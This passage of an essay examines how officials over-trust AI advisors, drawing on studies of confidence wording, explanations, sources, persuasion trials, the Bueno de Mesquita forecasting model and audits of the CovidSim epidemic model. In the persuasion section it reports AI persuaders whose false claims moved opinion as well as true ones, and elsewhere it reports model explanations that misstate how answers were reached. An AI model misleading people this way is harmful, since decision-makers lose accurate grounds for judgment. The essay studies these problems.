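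People relied even more on plain statements ("The answer is…") than on emphatic ones. Models seldom express a degree of confidence unless asked, so an official who uses a chatbot in the ordinary way will mostly read the plain statements that people trust most. Emphatic wording was also a poor guide to accuracy, since GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it sounded certain and the two Llama models were about equally accurate whatever their tone.

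Hedging means different things in different languages. GPT-4o used weak expressions such as "I think" in most of its Japanese answers, but study participants relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. Two allied staffs could therefore receive the same cautious assessment in two languages and treat it quite differently.

### Length without better judgment

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether readers can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The 301 participants read answers to exam and trivia questions and estimated the chance that each was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities the models computed for their answers, which users do not normally see.

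One of the study's measures, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The explanations left out much of the information about reliability that the internal probabilities contained.

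In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Some were about 100 words long, some were about 30, and some were only a phrase such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Longer explanations made readers more confident but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

Readers were less confident when the model wrote that it was "not sure". Their confidence also tracked accuracy better when the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability. But their own answers did not improve, mostly because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

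A multiple-choice test probably understates the value of such doubt. A minister who learns that an assessment is shaky can wait, ask for satellite images or telephone an ambassador, but the participants could do none of these things. The models are also old, and the researchers chose questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time. Newer models would do much better on the same questions, which would narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy there. Readers may not have become any better at noticing the remaining errors.

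### Explanations, sources and the effort of checking

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a main experiment in which 308 people answered hard factual questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. The table gives the share of participants who submitted Theta's answer as their own.

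| Theta gave | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. The figures in the last column are high partly because Kim and her colleagues picked questions that most people get wrong unaided, so some participants would have chosen the wrong answer without Theta. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the figures themselves.

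Explanations also discouraged follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, participants said they would ask a follow-up question 65% of the time, but this fell to 28% when it included one. This may be the more serious effect for a leader's adviser, because follow-up questions often reveal mistakes.

The benefit of sources has limits. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source. Those who clicked were right more often when Theta was wrong (37% against 24%), though they may have been more careful anyway. The links in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the references that language models supply.

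Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. When asked whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, it answered yes, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants could have refuted this answer by dividing one number by the other, which gives about half. They still followed wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contained such a contradiction, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Only three questions had this flaw, and the researchers did not assign it at random.

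An earlier experiment found that a language model's explanations helped people check claims overall but misled them when the explanations were wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people, 16 in each condition, to judge claims written to fool them. People with no help were right 59% of the time, compared with 73% for people given passages from Wikipedia and 74% for people given explanations by GPT-3.5. People with explanations took about one minute per claim, while those with passages took two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people without help and 54% for people with passages on the same claims.

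Let a be the share of claims on which the model is right. Using the accuracy that Si and colleagues measured in each case, the expected accuracy of a reader is

with explanations: 0.87a + 0.35(1 − a)

with passages: 0.79a + 0.54(1 − a)

Readers would do equally well with the model's explanations or the passages if the model were right about 70% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, readers would be right 84% of the time with explanations and 78% with passages. If it were right 60% of the time, those figures would be 66% and 69%. The break-even point is uncertain because each condition had only 16 people, and it would move if readers grew more wary of a worse model. Still, the calculation suggests why relying on explanations can help a staff officer with routine questions but hurt with the unusual ones that make up a crisis.

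How people react to an explanation also depends on how hard it is to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, studied this in 2022 with mazes. A simulated AI named an exit and was sometimes wrong. One group saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, while another got it as a written list of moves ("left, left, up…"). The group with the written list followed wrong answers more often than the group with the highlighted route, but no more often than people who got no explanation. In a small follow-up, the highlighting turned blue wherever the route passed through a wall, and none of the 15 participants followed a wrong answer.

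A list of moves is tedious to read, so processing fluency cannot explain this result. People skipped the check because it took effort, and they stopped skipping it once the error was obvious. A paragraph about a rival's intentions may be pleasant to read, but like the written list, it takes effort to check. Checking it can take hours, and its errors are not as easy to see as a line through a wall.

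### Persuasion trials

In most of the experiments so far, the model answered a question and the reader decided what to do with the answer, but other trials have tested language models that try to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders. Members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked by text with a person or a model for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

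The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI moved it by a further 4.6 points. The AI also beat fundraisers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations, by 5.9 points. In a separate test with real money, the AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence in the pound, while professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

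Speed and volume seem to explain most of the difference. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims closely predicted persuasive effect (R² = 0.89).

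A correlation across a dozen or so groups cannot prove that the claims caused the persuasion. The experiment with slower replies changed several things at once, including how long people had to think. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), provides stronger evidence because it assigned the models' instructions at random, so the number of claims varied for reasons unrelated to the person in the conversation. It also found that conversations with more claims were more persuasive.

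An emphatic style did not account for the AI's success. The models used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, although they also hedged less, and adjusting for these differences did not shrink their lead. Rathi and colleagues also found a preference for plain statements. Both results count against the idea that people believe chatbots because they sound so confident. People seem to respond mainly to how much material a chatbot provides and whether it expresses any doubt.

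Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether the participant thought the other side had made things up (r = 0.05). Participants also did not have time to check much. People in Si's experiment needed two and a half minutes per claim even with the relevant passages in front of them, and at that rate 37 claims would take more than an hour and a half.

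These results do not carry over directly to a government. The researchers told the models to persuade, an instruction officials would not normally give, and the participants were survey volunteers who had no staff to consult. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. This is more reassuring for elections than for decisions that leaders make within a day of reading the advice.

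### The authority of figures

The historical cases suggest that leaders would not be safer with numbers, and historians have a good explanation. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Theodore Porter argues that officials turn to quantification when outsiders distrust their judgment. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, developed elaborate cost-benefit rules for dams and harbours while railways, power companies and rival agencies were attacking its projects. A figure produced by fixed rules looks impersonal, so an official who relies on it seems to exercise no discretion.

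On this view, the rules are useful even when the figure is rough, because they limit favouritism and give opponents something specific to criticise. But choosing the rules also takes judgment, as choosing VRYAN's weights did.

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether mathematics impresses educated readers. He showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one in anthropology and one in sociology. He added a sentence to some of the abstracts with an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense there. Washington Monthly reported that the equation impressed readers with degrees in the humanities and social sciences, but not those with degrees in mathematics and the sciences.

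This seems to contradict Oppenheimer's finding that readers thought less of authors who wrote in a needlessly difficult way. The reader's knowledge may explain the difference. Most people can tell when a long word is unnecessary, but someone who cannot follow an equation cannot tell that it is pointless, and may attribute the difficulty to the author's expertise. If so, a leader is most likely to over-trust technical-looking material in the fields she knows least.

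Cautious language can also make writing seem more credible. In *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, participants rated research abstracts 0.3 to 0.5 points higher on a five-point scale when the findings were stated in vague statistical terms instead of as plain claims about cause and effect. A chatbot that adds the usual caveats to every paragraph may gain credibility from them without showing the reader which paragraph to doubt.

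Prose can also hide disagreement. In 1951 American intelligence officers agreed that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. If they had stated the odds as numbers, they would have discovered the disagreement before the document went out. But prose can include reasons, exceptions and minority views that a single score leaves out.

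These experiments do not settle whether numbers or prose mislead leaders more, because none compared a group of officials given a score with a group given a paragraph about the same crisis. The two forms do fail in different ways, which are easier to see when the same assessment is written in both.

### One assessment in three forms

A defence minister wants to know whether a neighbour's army will cross the border in the next 30 days. She could receive any of the following:

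- **A score:** "Border threat index: 72 out of 100."
- **A probability with a range:** "35% chance of a crossing within 30 days (range 20% to 50%)."
- **A confident paragraph:** "The build-up has gone beyond routine signalling. Fuel convoys have reached the forward depots, field hospitals are open, and the president's speeches echo those before the last incursion. These signs point clearly to an operation in the coming weeks."

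With the score, she can check the construction if her staff hand over the formula. Suppose it is

index = 0.5 × troops + 0.3 × supplies + 0.2 × rhetoric

and analysts rated these at 80, 70 and 55. The sum is 40 + 21 + 11 = 72. If she thinks the troop rating should be 60, she can see that the index falls to 62. But no event could prove the score wrong, because it does not refer to one. Without the formula, all she can do is compare 72 with last month's figure.

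The probability is for a specific event by a specific deadline, so she can record the source's forecasts and compare them with what happens. If the source gives 35% on 40 occasions, the event should follow on about 14 of them. She can also use the figure to decide. If reinforcing the border costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, it is worthwhile at any probability above 10%, whether the true figure is nearer 20% or 50%. If it costs 30% of that loss, the answer depends on where in that range the true figure lies, and she should find out more first. She still cannot see where the 35% came from.

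The reader can check three facts in the paragraph, and perhaps all of them are correct, but the conclusion may still be wrong. Suppose the same signs had appeared before five earlier build-ups, four of which ended as exercises. The paragraph mentions only the one that led to an incursion. She also cannot hold the source to "clearly" or "the coming weeks", because these words are so vague that the source could later claim to have meant almost anything.

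A better paragraph would have been more useful to her than either number: "The same signs came before four exercises that ended quietly. A crossing is less likely than not. Bridging equipment near the river would change this view." It includes the contrary evidence, a rough probability and something for her staff to look for. A language model can write both versions equally fluently and put "72 out of 100" or "35%" at the top of either one, often without using a formula to calculate the number.

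## One advisor for every question

A crisis decision model can be wrong about its own subject, but it produces no output on subjects its builders left out. Suppose the minister facing a new virus also wants to know whether a hostile neighbour will use the outbreak to seize a disputed island. The SIR model's inputs are the transmission rate, the recovery rate and the population size. It has no input for the neighbour's intentions, so the minister must ask somebody else.

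The list of inputs also shows what a projection leaves out. If school closures aren't on the list, the projection cannot have allowed for them, and one of the minister's aides could find this out in a few minutes. A chatbot will answer the questions about the virus and the island within seconds and in the same tone. If it mentions schools, the minister still cannot tell how much they affected its estimate.

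People can still read too much into a narrow model's results, as the KGB did with VRYAN. But the KGB's analysts had to infer intentions from strength themselves, and a sceptic could have challenged that inference. A language model makes such inferences as part of its answer.

### One set of inputs for many disputes

Some models fall between these two extremes. From the early 1980s, CIA analysts used an expected-utility model, built by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, to forecast how political disputes would end. His *Judging Judgment* (2010) lists 18 questions that users put to the model, including what policy Egypt would adopt towards Israel, who would replace Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed.

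The analyst had to reduce any dispute to one scale of possible outcomes and give three numbers for each actor. Position is the outcome the actor is asking for, capability is the most influence it could exert, and salience is the priority it gives the issue. *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, by Scholz, Calbert and Smith, reprints his inputs for a European dispute over how many years to wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars.

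| Country | Capability | Position (years) | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.16 | 4 | 80 |
| Netherlands | 0.08 | 4 | 80 |
| Denmark | 0.05 | 4 | 100 |
| Luxembourg | 0.03 | 4 | 20 |
| Greece | 0.08 | 7 | 70 |
| Belgium | 0.08 | 7 | 40 |
| Ireland | 0.05 | 7 | 10 |
| UK | 0.16 | 10 | 90 |
| France | 0.16 | 10 | 60 |
| Italy | 0.16 | 10 | 60 |

The program takes every pair of countries and works out whether each would gain by challenging the other. Take the UK, which wants ten years, and Germany, which wants four. Each country backs the side closer to its own position, with a weight of capability times salience. The three countries at seven years are equally far from both and drop out. The weights of the countries at ten years add up to 33.6 and those of the countries at four years to 24.8, so if it came to a contest the UK would win with probability

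33.6 / (33.6 + 24.8) = 58%

The model treats Germany's salience, here 80%, as the chance that Germany will resist. The UK wins if Germany doesn't resist and has a 58% chance of winning if it does, so its overall chance is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.58, or about 66%. The program gives each possible outcome a utility, which measures how much the UK would like it, and compares the expected utility of challenging Germany with that of leaving it alone. After doing this for every pair of countries, the program moves each country to the best offer it has received and starts another round.

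For the car dispute, the model forecast a delay of 8.35 years, and the governments settled on 8.83. The average of the ten positions, weighted by capability and salience, is 7.4 years, so in this case the model's additional steps made the forecast more accurate.

A reader who knows nothing about game theory can still examine the table and doubt that Greece cared seven times as much as Ireland, or notice that the car manufacturers are missing. If nobody available can say who the actors are or what they want, the analyst cannot run the game-theory model, but a language model will still produce a forecast.

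### The claim of 90% accuracy

Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, said in Science News' *Mathematical Fortune-Telling* that he had used the model well over a thousand times and found it more than 90% accurate. According to a Hoover Institution article, the CIA had tested it against its own analysts on scores of issues before anyone knew the outcomes. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, cites accuracy of about 90% over more than 1,700 cases, but writes that the meaning of this figure "is not as clear as I would like", because most of the assessments do not explain how they measured accuracy.

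Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, pointed out in 2002 that the analysts who supplied the inputs were also right about 90% of the time, by the same CIA evaluation. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had left out Feder's distinction between forecasts that were roughly right and those that hit the "bull's eye". The model hit the bull's eye about 60% of the time, twice as often as the analysts. This is a good reply if Feder scored the forecasts fairly, but outsiders cannot check because the CIA has not released the dates of the questions.

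In *Reading tarot on K Street*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock called for independent scoring of all political forecasters. He objected that a 90% hit rate means little unless we know how hard the questions were, since a meteorologist can do as well by predicting no rain in Phoenix. He also suspected that Bueno de Mesquita's model might only be averaging the experts' views. Bueno de Mesquita answered that the questions were difficult and that he and others had published hundreds of forecasts before the events.

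Tests on European Union decisions support part of Tetlock's suspicion. The political scientist Christopher Achen found that a weighted average of the starting positions, like the 7.4 years above, did as well as or better than the more complicated models. On nine issues for which Bueno de Mesquita had full data, his original model had a median error of 18.5%, compared with 12.5% for the weighted average. A newer model, which adds a fourth input for how firmly each actor will hold to its position, had a median error of 7.7%, though nine issues is a very small sample.

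His explanation is that EU governments bargain cooperatively and trade favours over many years, whereas he designed the model for disputes in which actors can coerce each other. He also says the model will not reliably predict outcomes that depend purely on market forces, yet one of the 18 questions was the price of crude oil. Including it may be defensible, because a few large producers can move the price, but it shows how easily users apply a tool to new kinds of questions once it has a reputation. The 90% figure describes the disputes in the CIA's sample and does not apply to EU decisions, although the inputs have the same names.

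Seeing the inputs also helps less when the calculation is obscure. Bueno de Mesquita did not publish the program's code, which belonged to his former firm. Scholz and his colleagues, who worked for Australia's defence research organisation, had to piece the method together from papers whose formulas sometimes disagreed. Their version broadly matched his published results for the car dispute but gave "wildly different" ones for another of his examples. Their forecast for the car dispute also depended on when the user stopped the program. It was 8.4 years after the first round, 9.9 after each of the next four and 7.4 after the sixth.

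### How trust moves between subjects

A minister has many signs of where a human adviser's competence ends. An epidemiologist and a specialist on a neighbouring country's army have different job titles and work in different buildings, and each will usually decline to answer the other's questions. A leader loses these signs by putting every question to one chatbot, as President Trump could with Grok, which he reportedly uses. Ibrahim and colleagues warn of an "illusion of universal competence", in which a model's versatility hides its weaknesses in particular fields. However, they argue from the literature and do not measure how widespread the illusion is.

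The best measurements come from *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024). The researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and then let them revise their estimate. They collected nearly 19,000 such responses across 79 kinds of task, from academic subjects to logic puzzles.

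For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. Seeing a model get a question about a television sitcom right, for example, was unlikely to change anyone's view of its arithmetic. This counts against the idea that a good answer on one subject makes people trust a model on every other. But the experiment measured the effect of a single answer, and an official who has used the same chatbot every day for a year has seen thousands. People's first estimates may also have been high already, so a lack of revision does not mean a lack of trust.

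When people did generalise from one answer to another, they were sometimes wrong. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, answered an economics question correctly, and people who saw this became more confident that it could do a short sum, which it then got wrong. It also correctly answered a question about where one footballer was playing after a series of swaps, but failed on a nearly identical question about her teammate. Generalising between the two footballer questions would have been sound for a person, who would almost certainly get the second right after getting the first.

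Such mistakes can make a better model do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. The second is at least as good on every question. But suppose its users conclude that it can do all mathematics and give it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, while users of the first give it only arithmetic. The first model is right every time and the second two times out of three. The second still does more useful work, so whether its users are worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does them.

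To test this with real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched what each model could do:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the probability people gave that it was right, and α sets how much credit they earn for doubting a wrong answer. A high α represents a cautious user: with α at 99, she relies on a model's answer only if she is at least 99% sure the answer is right.

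Of the eight models, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when α was 1 and worst when α was 99. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence is thin, because the scores at α = 99 ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for a much smaller model, and the beliefs in this test came from a statistical model of the participants.

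Two other studies from 2024 help explain such errors. The economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found that people expect AI to struggle with the same things as humans, so their participants read too much into an AI's success on a problem that people find hard and its failure on an easy one. In *Nature*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported that newer versions of three families of language models solved more hard problems but still made mistakes on easy ones. Someone who sees a chatbot explain missile guidance correctly may therefore trust it too much on simpler matters.

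All of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced. The results are probably still a fair guide to how people generalise, but they cannot show how often current models would perform worse than people expect.

### Work that looks equally suitable

People who know a field well can also misjudge where a model is competent. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants from the Boston Consulting Group, some working with GPT-4 and some without. In one set of tasks, which involved inventing and marketing a new shoe, the consultants with GPT-4 finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better.

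Another task asked consultants to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interviews with staff. Details in the interviews changed how the figures should be read, and GPT-4 tended to miss them. Consultants without AI reached the right answer about 84% of the time. Those with GPT-4 did so 70% of the time, or 60% if they had also been briefly trained to use it. The researchers call the uneven boundary between what a model can and cannot do a "jagged technological frontier".

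The researchers had looked for a task that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the experiment does not show how often consultants encounter such tasks. Newer models would probably solve this case. The more lasting result is that both assignments were ordinary work to the consultants, and many accepted the model's help on the one where it misled them.

Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, found a similar unevenness when they questioned Microsoft's Copilot, then running on GPT-4 Turbo, about military work. It summarised a handbook and a mission report well. It also proposed using language models to simulate adversaries in war games and plan supply routes. The researchers had to ask further questions before it added that these models handle complex scenarios badly and, in logistics, are suited mainly to text and paperwork. An officer who stopped at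 the first answer would not have seen those limits. The later answers are not entirely reliable either, because the model may have been echoing the researchers' evident doubts.

### An average that hides a weak subject

Suppose an advisor is right 95% of the time on facts and 60% of the time when it predicts what foreign leaders will do. These rates are only illustrative, since measured forecasting accuracy varies with the model and the question. An official asks it 100 questions, of which 90 are about facts and 10 are predictions. Its average accuracy is

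0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

If she trusts every answer at this rate, she underestimates the advisor's accuracy on factual questions by 3.5 percentage points and overestimates its accuracy on predictions by 31.5. The advisor makes about 4.5 errors on the 90 factual questions and 4 on the 10 predictions, so predictions account for nearly half of the errors despite being a tenth of her questions.

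The error matters when she acts on the predictions. Suppose acting on a correct prediction gains one unit and acting on a wrong one loses three, so she should act only on predictions that are at least 75% reliable. She believes they are 91.5% reliable, so she expects to gain an average of 0.915 − 3 × 0.085 = 0.66 units each time she acts. Because their true reliability is 60%, she instead loses an average of 0.6 units (0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6).

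If the developer releases a new version that is right on 99% of facts but no better at predictions, the average rises to 95.1%. If she goes by the average, she will trust the predictions more than before. The same happens if she starts asking the advisor ten times as many factual questions. In both cases she has good evidence that the advisor is reliable on facts, but she wrongly applies it to predictions.

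Vafa's results suggest that real people would not average so crudely, because most of the people studied treated unrelated questions separately. But an official may not see "How many tanks does the neighbour have?" and "Will its president use them?" as unrelated, since both concern the same country and often come up in the same conversation.

### What breadth is good for

Dividing advice among specialists also has drawbacks. The CIA's *Case for Holistic Intelligence*, a Cold War article, criticised the agency's habit of splitting problems by discipline. According to the article, political scientists and historians wrote the political intelligence, economists the economic, and physical scientists and engineers the reports on science and weapons, although these subjects had become increasingly interwoven.

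A single advisor can connect the findings of separate specialist models. If an outbreak closes a naval dockyard in a rival country, an epidemic model can project the number of cases and a military model can count the ships, but neither predicts that the autumn exercise will be late because the welders are ill. A language model given both reports might predict this. An official can then ask a specialist in each field to test their part of the prediction.

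If she does not, the breadth is dangerous, because no specialist is responsible for the link between the two subjects. In the reported case of the Chinese ship, the chatbot's mistake was in how it linked open sources to signals intelligence.

The better argument for general-purpose advisors is that people use them constantly, often on questions they can check, so visible errors may limit trust. An aide who asks a chatbot for dates, translations and summaries every day will catch some of its mistakes, whereas a minister may see an epidemic model once in her career. Vafa and colleagues' data offer some support. Their statistical model predicted that people would revise their view of a language model 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer, but only 32% of the time after a right one.

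Catching a language model's mistakes can keep an aide from trusting it too much, but the mistakes she can easily catch are in subjects where she has less need of that check. She can spot errors in dates and translations because the correct answers are easy to find, though she will see fewer of them as models improve. When a model predicts what a foreign leader will do, she learns whether it was right months later, if at all.

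Keeping a separate score for each subject would help. If the advisor in the example were right on 91.5% of its predictions, it would get four or more out of ten wrong less than 1% of the time. At its true rate of 60%, it would get four wrong on average. Ten recorded predictions would often be enough to show the official that its skill with facts does not extend to predictions about presidents, provided she learns the outcomes before she has to act on the next one.

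## Checking a model's assumptions and checking a language model's reasoning

An official who cannot wait to see whether a prediction comes true can check how the advisor reached it. With a crisis decision model, the official can review the inputs, assumptions and code. A language-model advisor has no such list to review, but it will explain any answer in plain words when asked. Researchers have found that these explanations often do not describe how the model reached its answer, and those that do not are a poor substitute for an audit.

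### The COVID-19 projections of March 2020

CovidSim simulates an epidemic person by person. It assigns millions of virtual people to households, schools and workplaces, and the virus spreads when they meet. Neil Ferguson, who had helped model the foot-and-mouth epidemic, and his team at Imperial College London adapted CovidSim from a program for planning against influenza.

*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published on 16 March 2020, projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments did nothing and nobody changed their behaviour, a scenario the team called unlikely. Isolating the sick, quarantining their households and shielding people over 70 would roughly halve the deaths, but patients would still need at least eight times as many intensive care beds as hospitals could supply. The team concluded that the only viable strategy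 was suppression, meaning measures strong enough to make the epidemic shrink.

The British government advised people to restrict their contacts that same day and imposed a mandatory lockdown from 23 March, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*. People have cited the model as one of the main reasons for the lockdown, according to a University of Cambridge article, though other groups were modelling the epidemic too. Ferguson's team also wrote that it had reached its conclusion only in the last few days, partly because experience in Italy and Britain had doubled one of the model's inputs, the estimated need for intensive care.

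Readers could challenge many of the report's assumptions. The team assumed that 30% of hospital patients would need critical care and, based on expert clinical opinion, that half of those would die. It also assumed that 70% of people with symptoms would isolate and that half of households would comply with quarantine. But the team did not publish the code at first, so outsiders could not check whether the program did what the report described.

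### Sensitivity analysis on a small scale

Suppose a government introduces measures that prevent 55% of infections. Its modellers are unsure of two inputs. The basic reproduction number, R0, may be 2.0 or 2.6, and the number of people infected at the start may be 100 or 130. With an R0 of 2.0, each case now infects 2.0 × 0.45 = 0.9 others, so the epidemic shrinks. With an R0 of 2.6 the figure is 1.17, and it grows. If immunity is still negligible, the number of new cases in the tenth round of infection, about nine weeks later, is

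new cases = starting cases × (0.45 × R0)^10

| | 100 cases at the start | 130 cases at the start |
|---|---|---|
| R0 = 2.0 | 35 | 45 |
| R0 = 2.6 | 481 | 625 |

Each input rises by 30%. Raising the starting number adds 30% to the result, while raising R0 multiplies it by almost 14. A modeller can express this as a share of the variance, the usual measure of how widely results are spread:

share due to an input = variance caused by that input alone / total variance

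If the four combinations are equally likely, R0 alone accounts for 96% of the variance and the starting number alone for 2%. Statisticians call these two shares first-order Sobol indices. The rest of the variance comes from the interaction between R0 and the starting number. The minister can use the indices to see where better information would help most. Here, she should pay for a study of how fast the virus spreads before paying for a more exact count of cases.

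The same table shows how a model can amplify uncertainty. The standard deviation is 13% of the average for each input but 88% for the results, almost seven times as much. The amplification is so strong because the measures are only just sufficient at one value of R0 and fall just short at the other.

Ferguson and colleagues had varied R0 themselves. The table below gives the deaths they projected in Great Britain over two years, first with no measures and then with case isolation, household quarantine, social distancing and school closures. In the second scenario, distancing and closures start whenever hospitals diagnose more than 60 new intensive care cases in a week.

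| R0 | No measures | All four measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 410,000 | 5,600 |
| 2.2 | 460,000 | 6,900 |
| 2.4 | 510,000 | 8,700 |
| 2.6 | 550,000 | 12,000 |

Over this range, deaths rise by about a third without measures and more than double with them. A minister deciding whether to act had a firm answer, because acting prevented hundreds of thousands of deaths on every row. The estimate of 8,700 deaths under suppression was much less reliable.

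### Three audits of CovidSim

The team later released the code on GitHub, a public site for sharing software. John Carmack, a programmer who helped prepare it, wrote that it had been a single 15,000-line file that people had worked on for a decade, according to posts reprinted in the forum thread *COVID-19 CovidSim Model*. Even if the team had made that file public unchanged, few outsiders could have followed it.

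An auditor's first question was whether the program would produce the same numbers again. By June 2020 Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, had rerun it for Codecheck, a scheme for testing whether others can reproduce published results. His figures mostly differed from the report's by less than 5%. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* attributes the differences to changes in the code, slightly different population data and averaging ten runs instead of using one, as the report had.

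Software engineers had called the code "horrible" and "a buggy mess", and the successful rerun answered part of that criticism. But a program can produce the same wrong result every time it runs, and Chawla (2020) pointed out in *Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts* that the rerun was not a review of the model's scientific accuracy.

In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) went further and measured how much the results depended on the inputs. They counted 940 parameters, many of which, such as those for vaccination, had no role in the COVID-19 simulations. With advice from the Imperial team, they chose 60 to vary in exploratory tests and kept the 19 that affected the results most. They then ran the program 3,000 times on a supercomputer for each of two scenarios.

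Three parameters produced about half of the variance in deaths in one scenario and two thirds in the other:

- the latent period, which is the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious
- the delay before people with symptoms isolate
- how far social distancing reduces contacts

The last two concern human behaviour and government policy, which no study of the virus could have settled in March 2020. A minister could have understood all three without reading any code.

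In the scenario with an R0 of 2.4 and early suppression, the standard deviation averaged 19.5% of the mean for the inputs and 61% for the projected deaths, so the model amplified the uncertainty by a factor of 3.13. In the other scenario, with an R0 of 2.6 and later intervention, the factor was 1.99. The average projection in the first scenario was almost twice the report's 8,700 deaths, and some unlikely combinations of inputs gave five or six times as many. Edeling and colleagues kept R0 and the thresholds for intervention fixed within each scenario, so the full uncertainty was larger.

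They also compared the projections with Britain's recorded deaths. Even with the uncertainty included, neither scenario matched the data well, and the first clearly projected too few deaths. One reason was that the epidemic had probably begun earlier than the report assumed. The team had never claimed that these settings would predict the coming months. But a minister who read 8,700 as a forecast would have been far too optimistic, whereas critics of lockdown usually call the model too pessimistic. Nobody could test the figure of 510,000 this way, because it assumed that Britain took no action.

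The audit also had practical limits. The researchers could reproduce the original results exactly only on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and their attempt on a Linux machine failed. They needed the modellers' help to choose which inputs to vary, so they were not entirely independent. Their paper appeared in February 2021, eleven months after the lockdown began. CovidSim could eventually be inspected, but when ministers decided on the lockdown, they had to rely on people who already understood the model.

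### Sources, repeated runs and altered prompts

Staff can begin checking a language model's answer by opening its sources to confirm that each one exists and supports the sentence that cites it. In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang examined four search engines that wrote answers with a language model. They found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, and that about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they accompanied. Those products have changed a great deal since. Even a good citation shows only that a claim has support, not whether the model would have reached the same conclusion without the source or which contrary sources it left out.

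Repeating the question in a new conversation tests whether the answer is stable. If a model calls an attack "likely" in 70% of runs and "unlikely" in the rest, five runs will all give "likely" about one time in six (0.7^5 = 17%), so an aide who stops at five may wrongly conclude that the assessment is firm. With ten runs the chance falls to 3%. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2024, used repetition to detect invented answers by sampling several replies, grouping them by meaning and treating wide disagreement as a warning. The method works for errors that vary from run to run, but not for a false claim that a model learned from many web pages and repeats every time.

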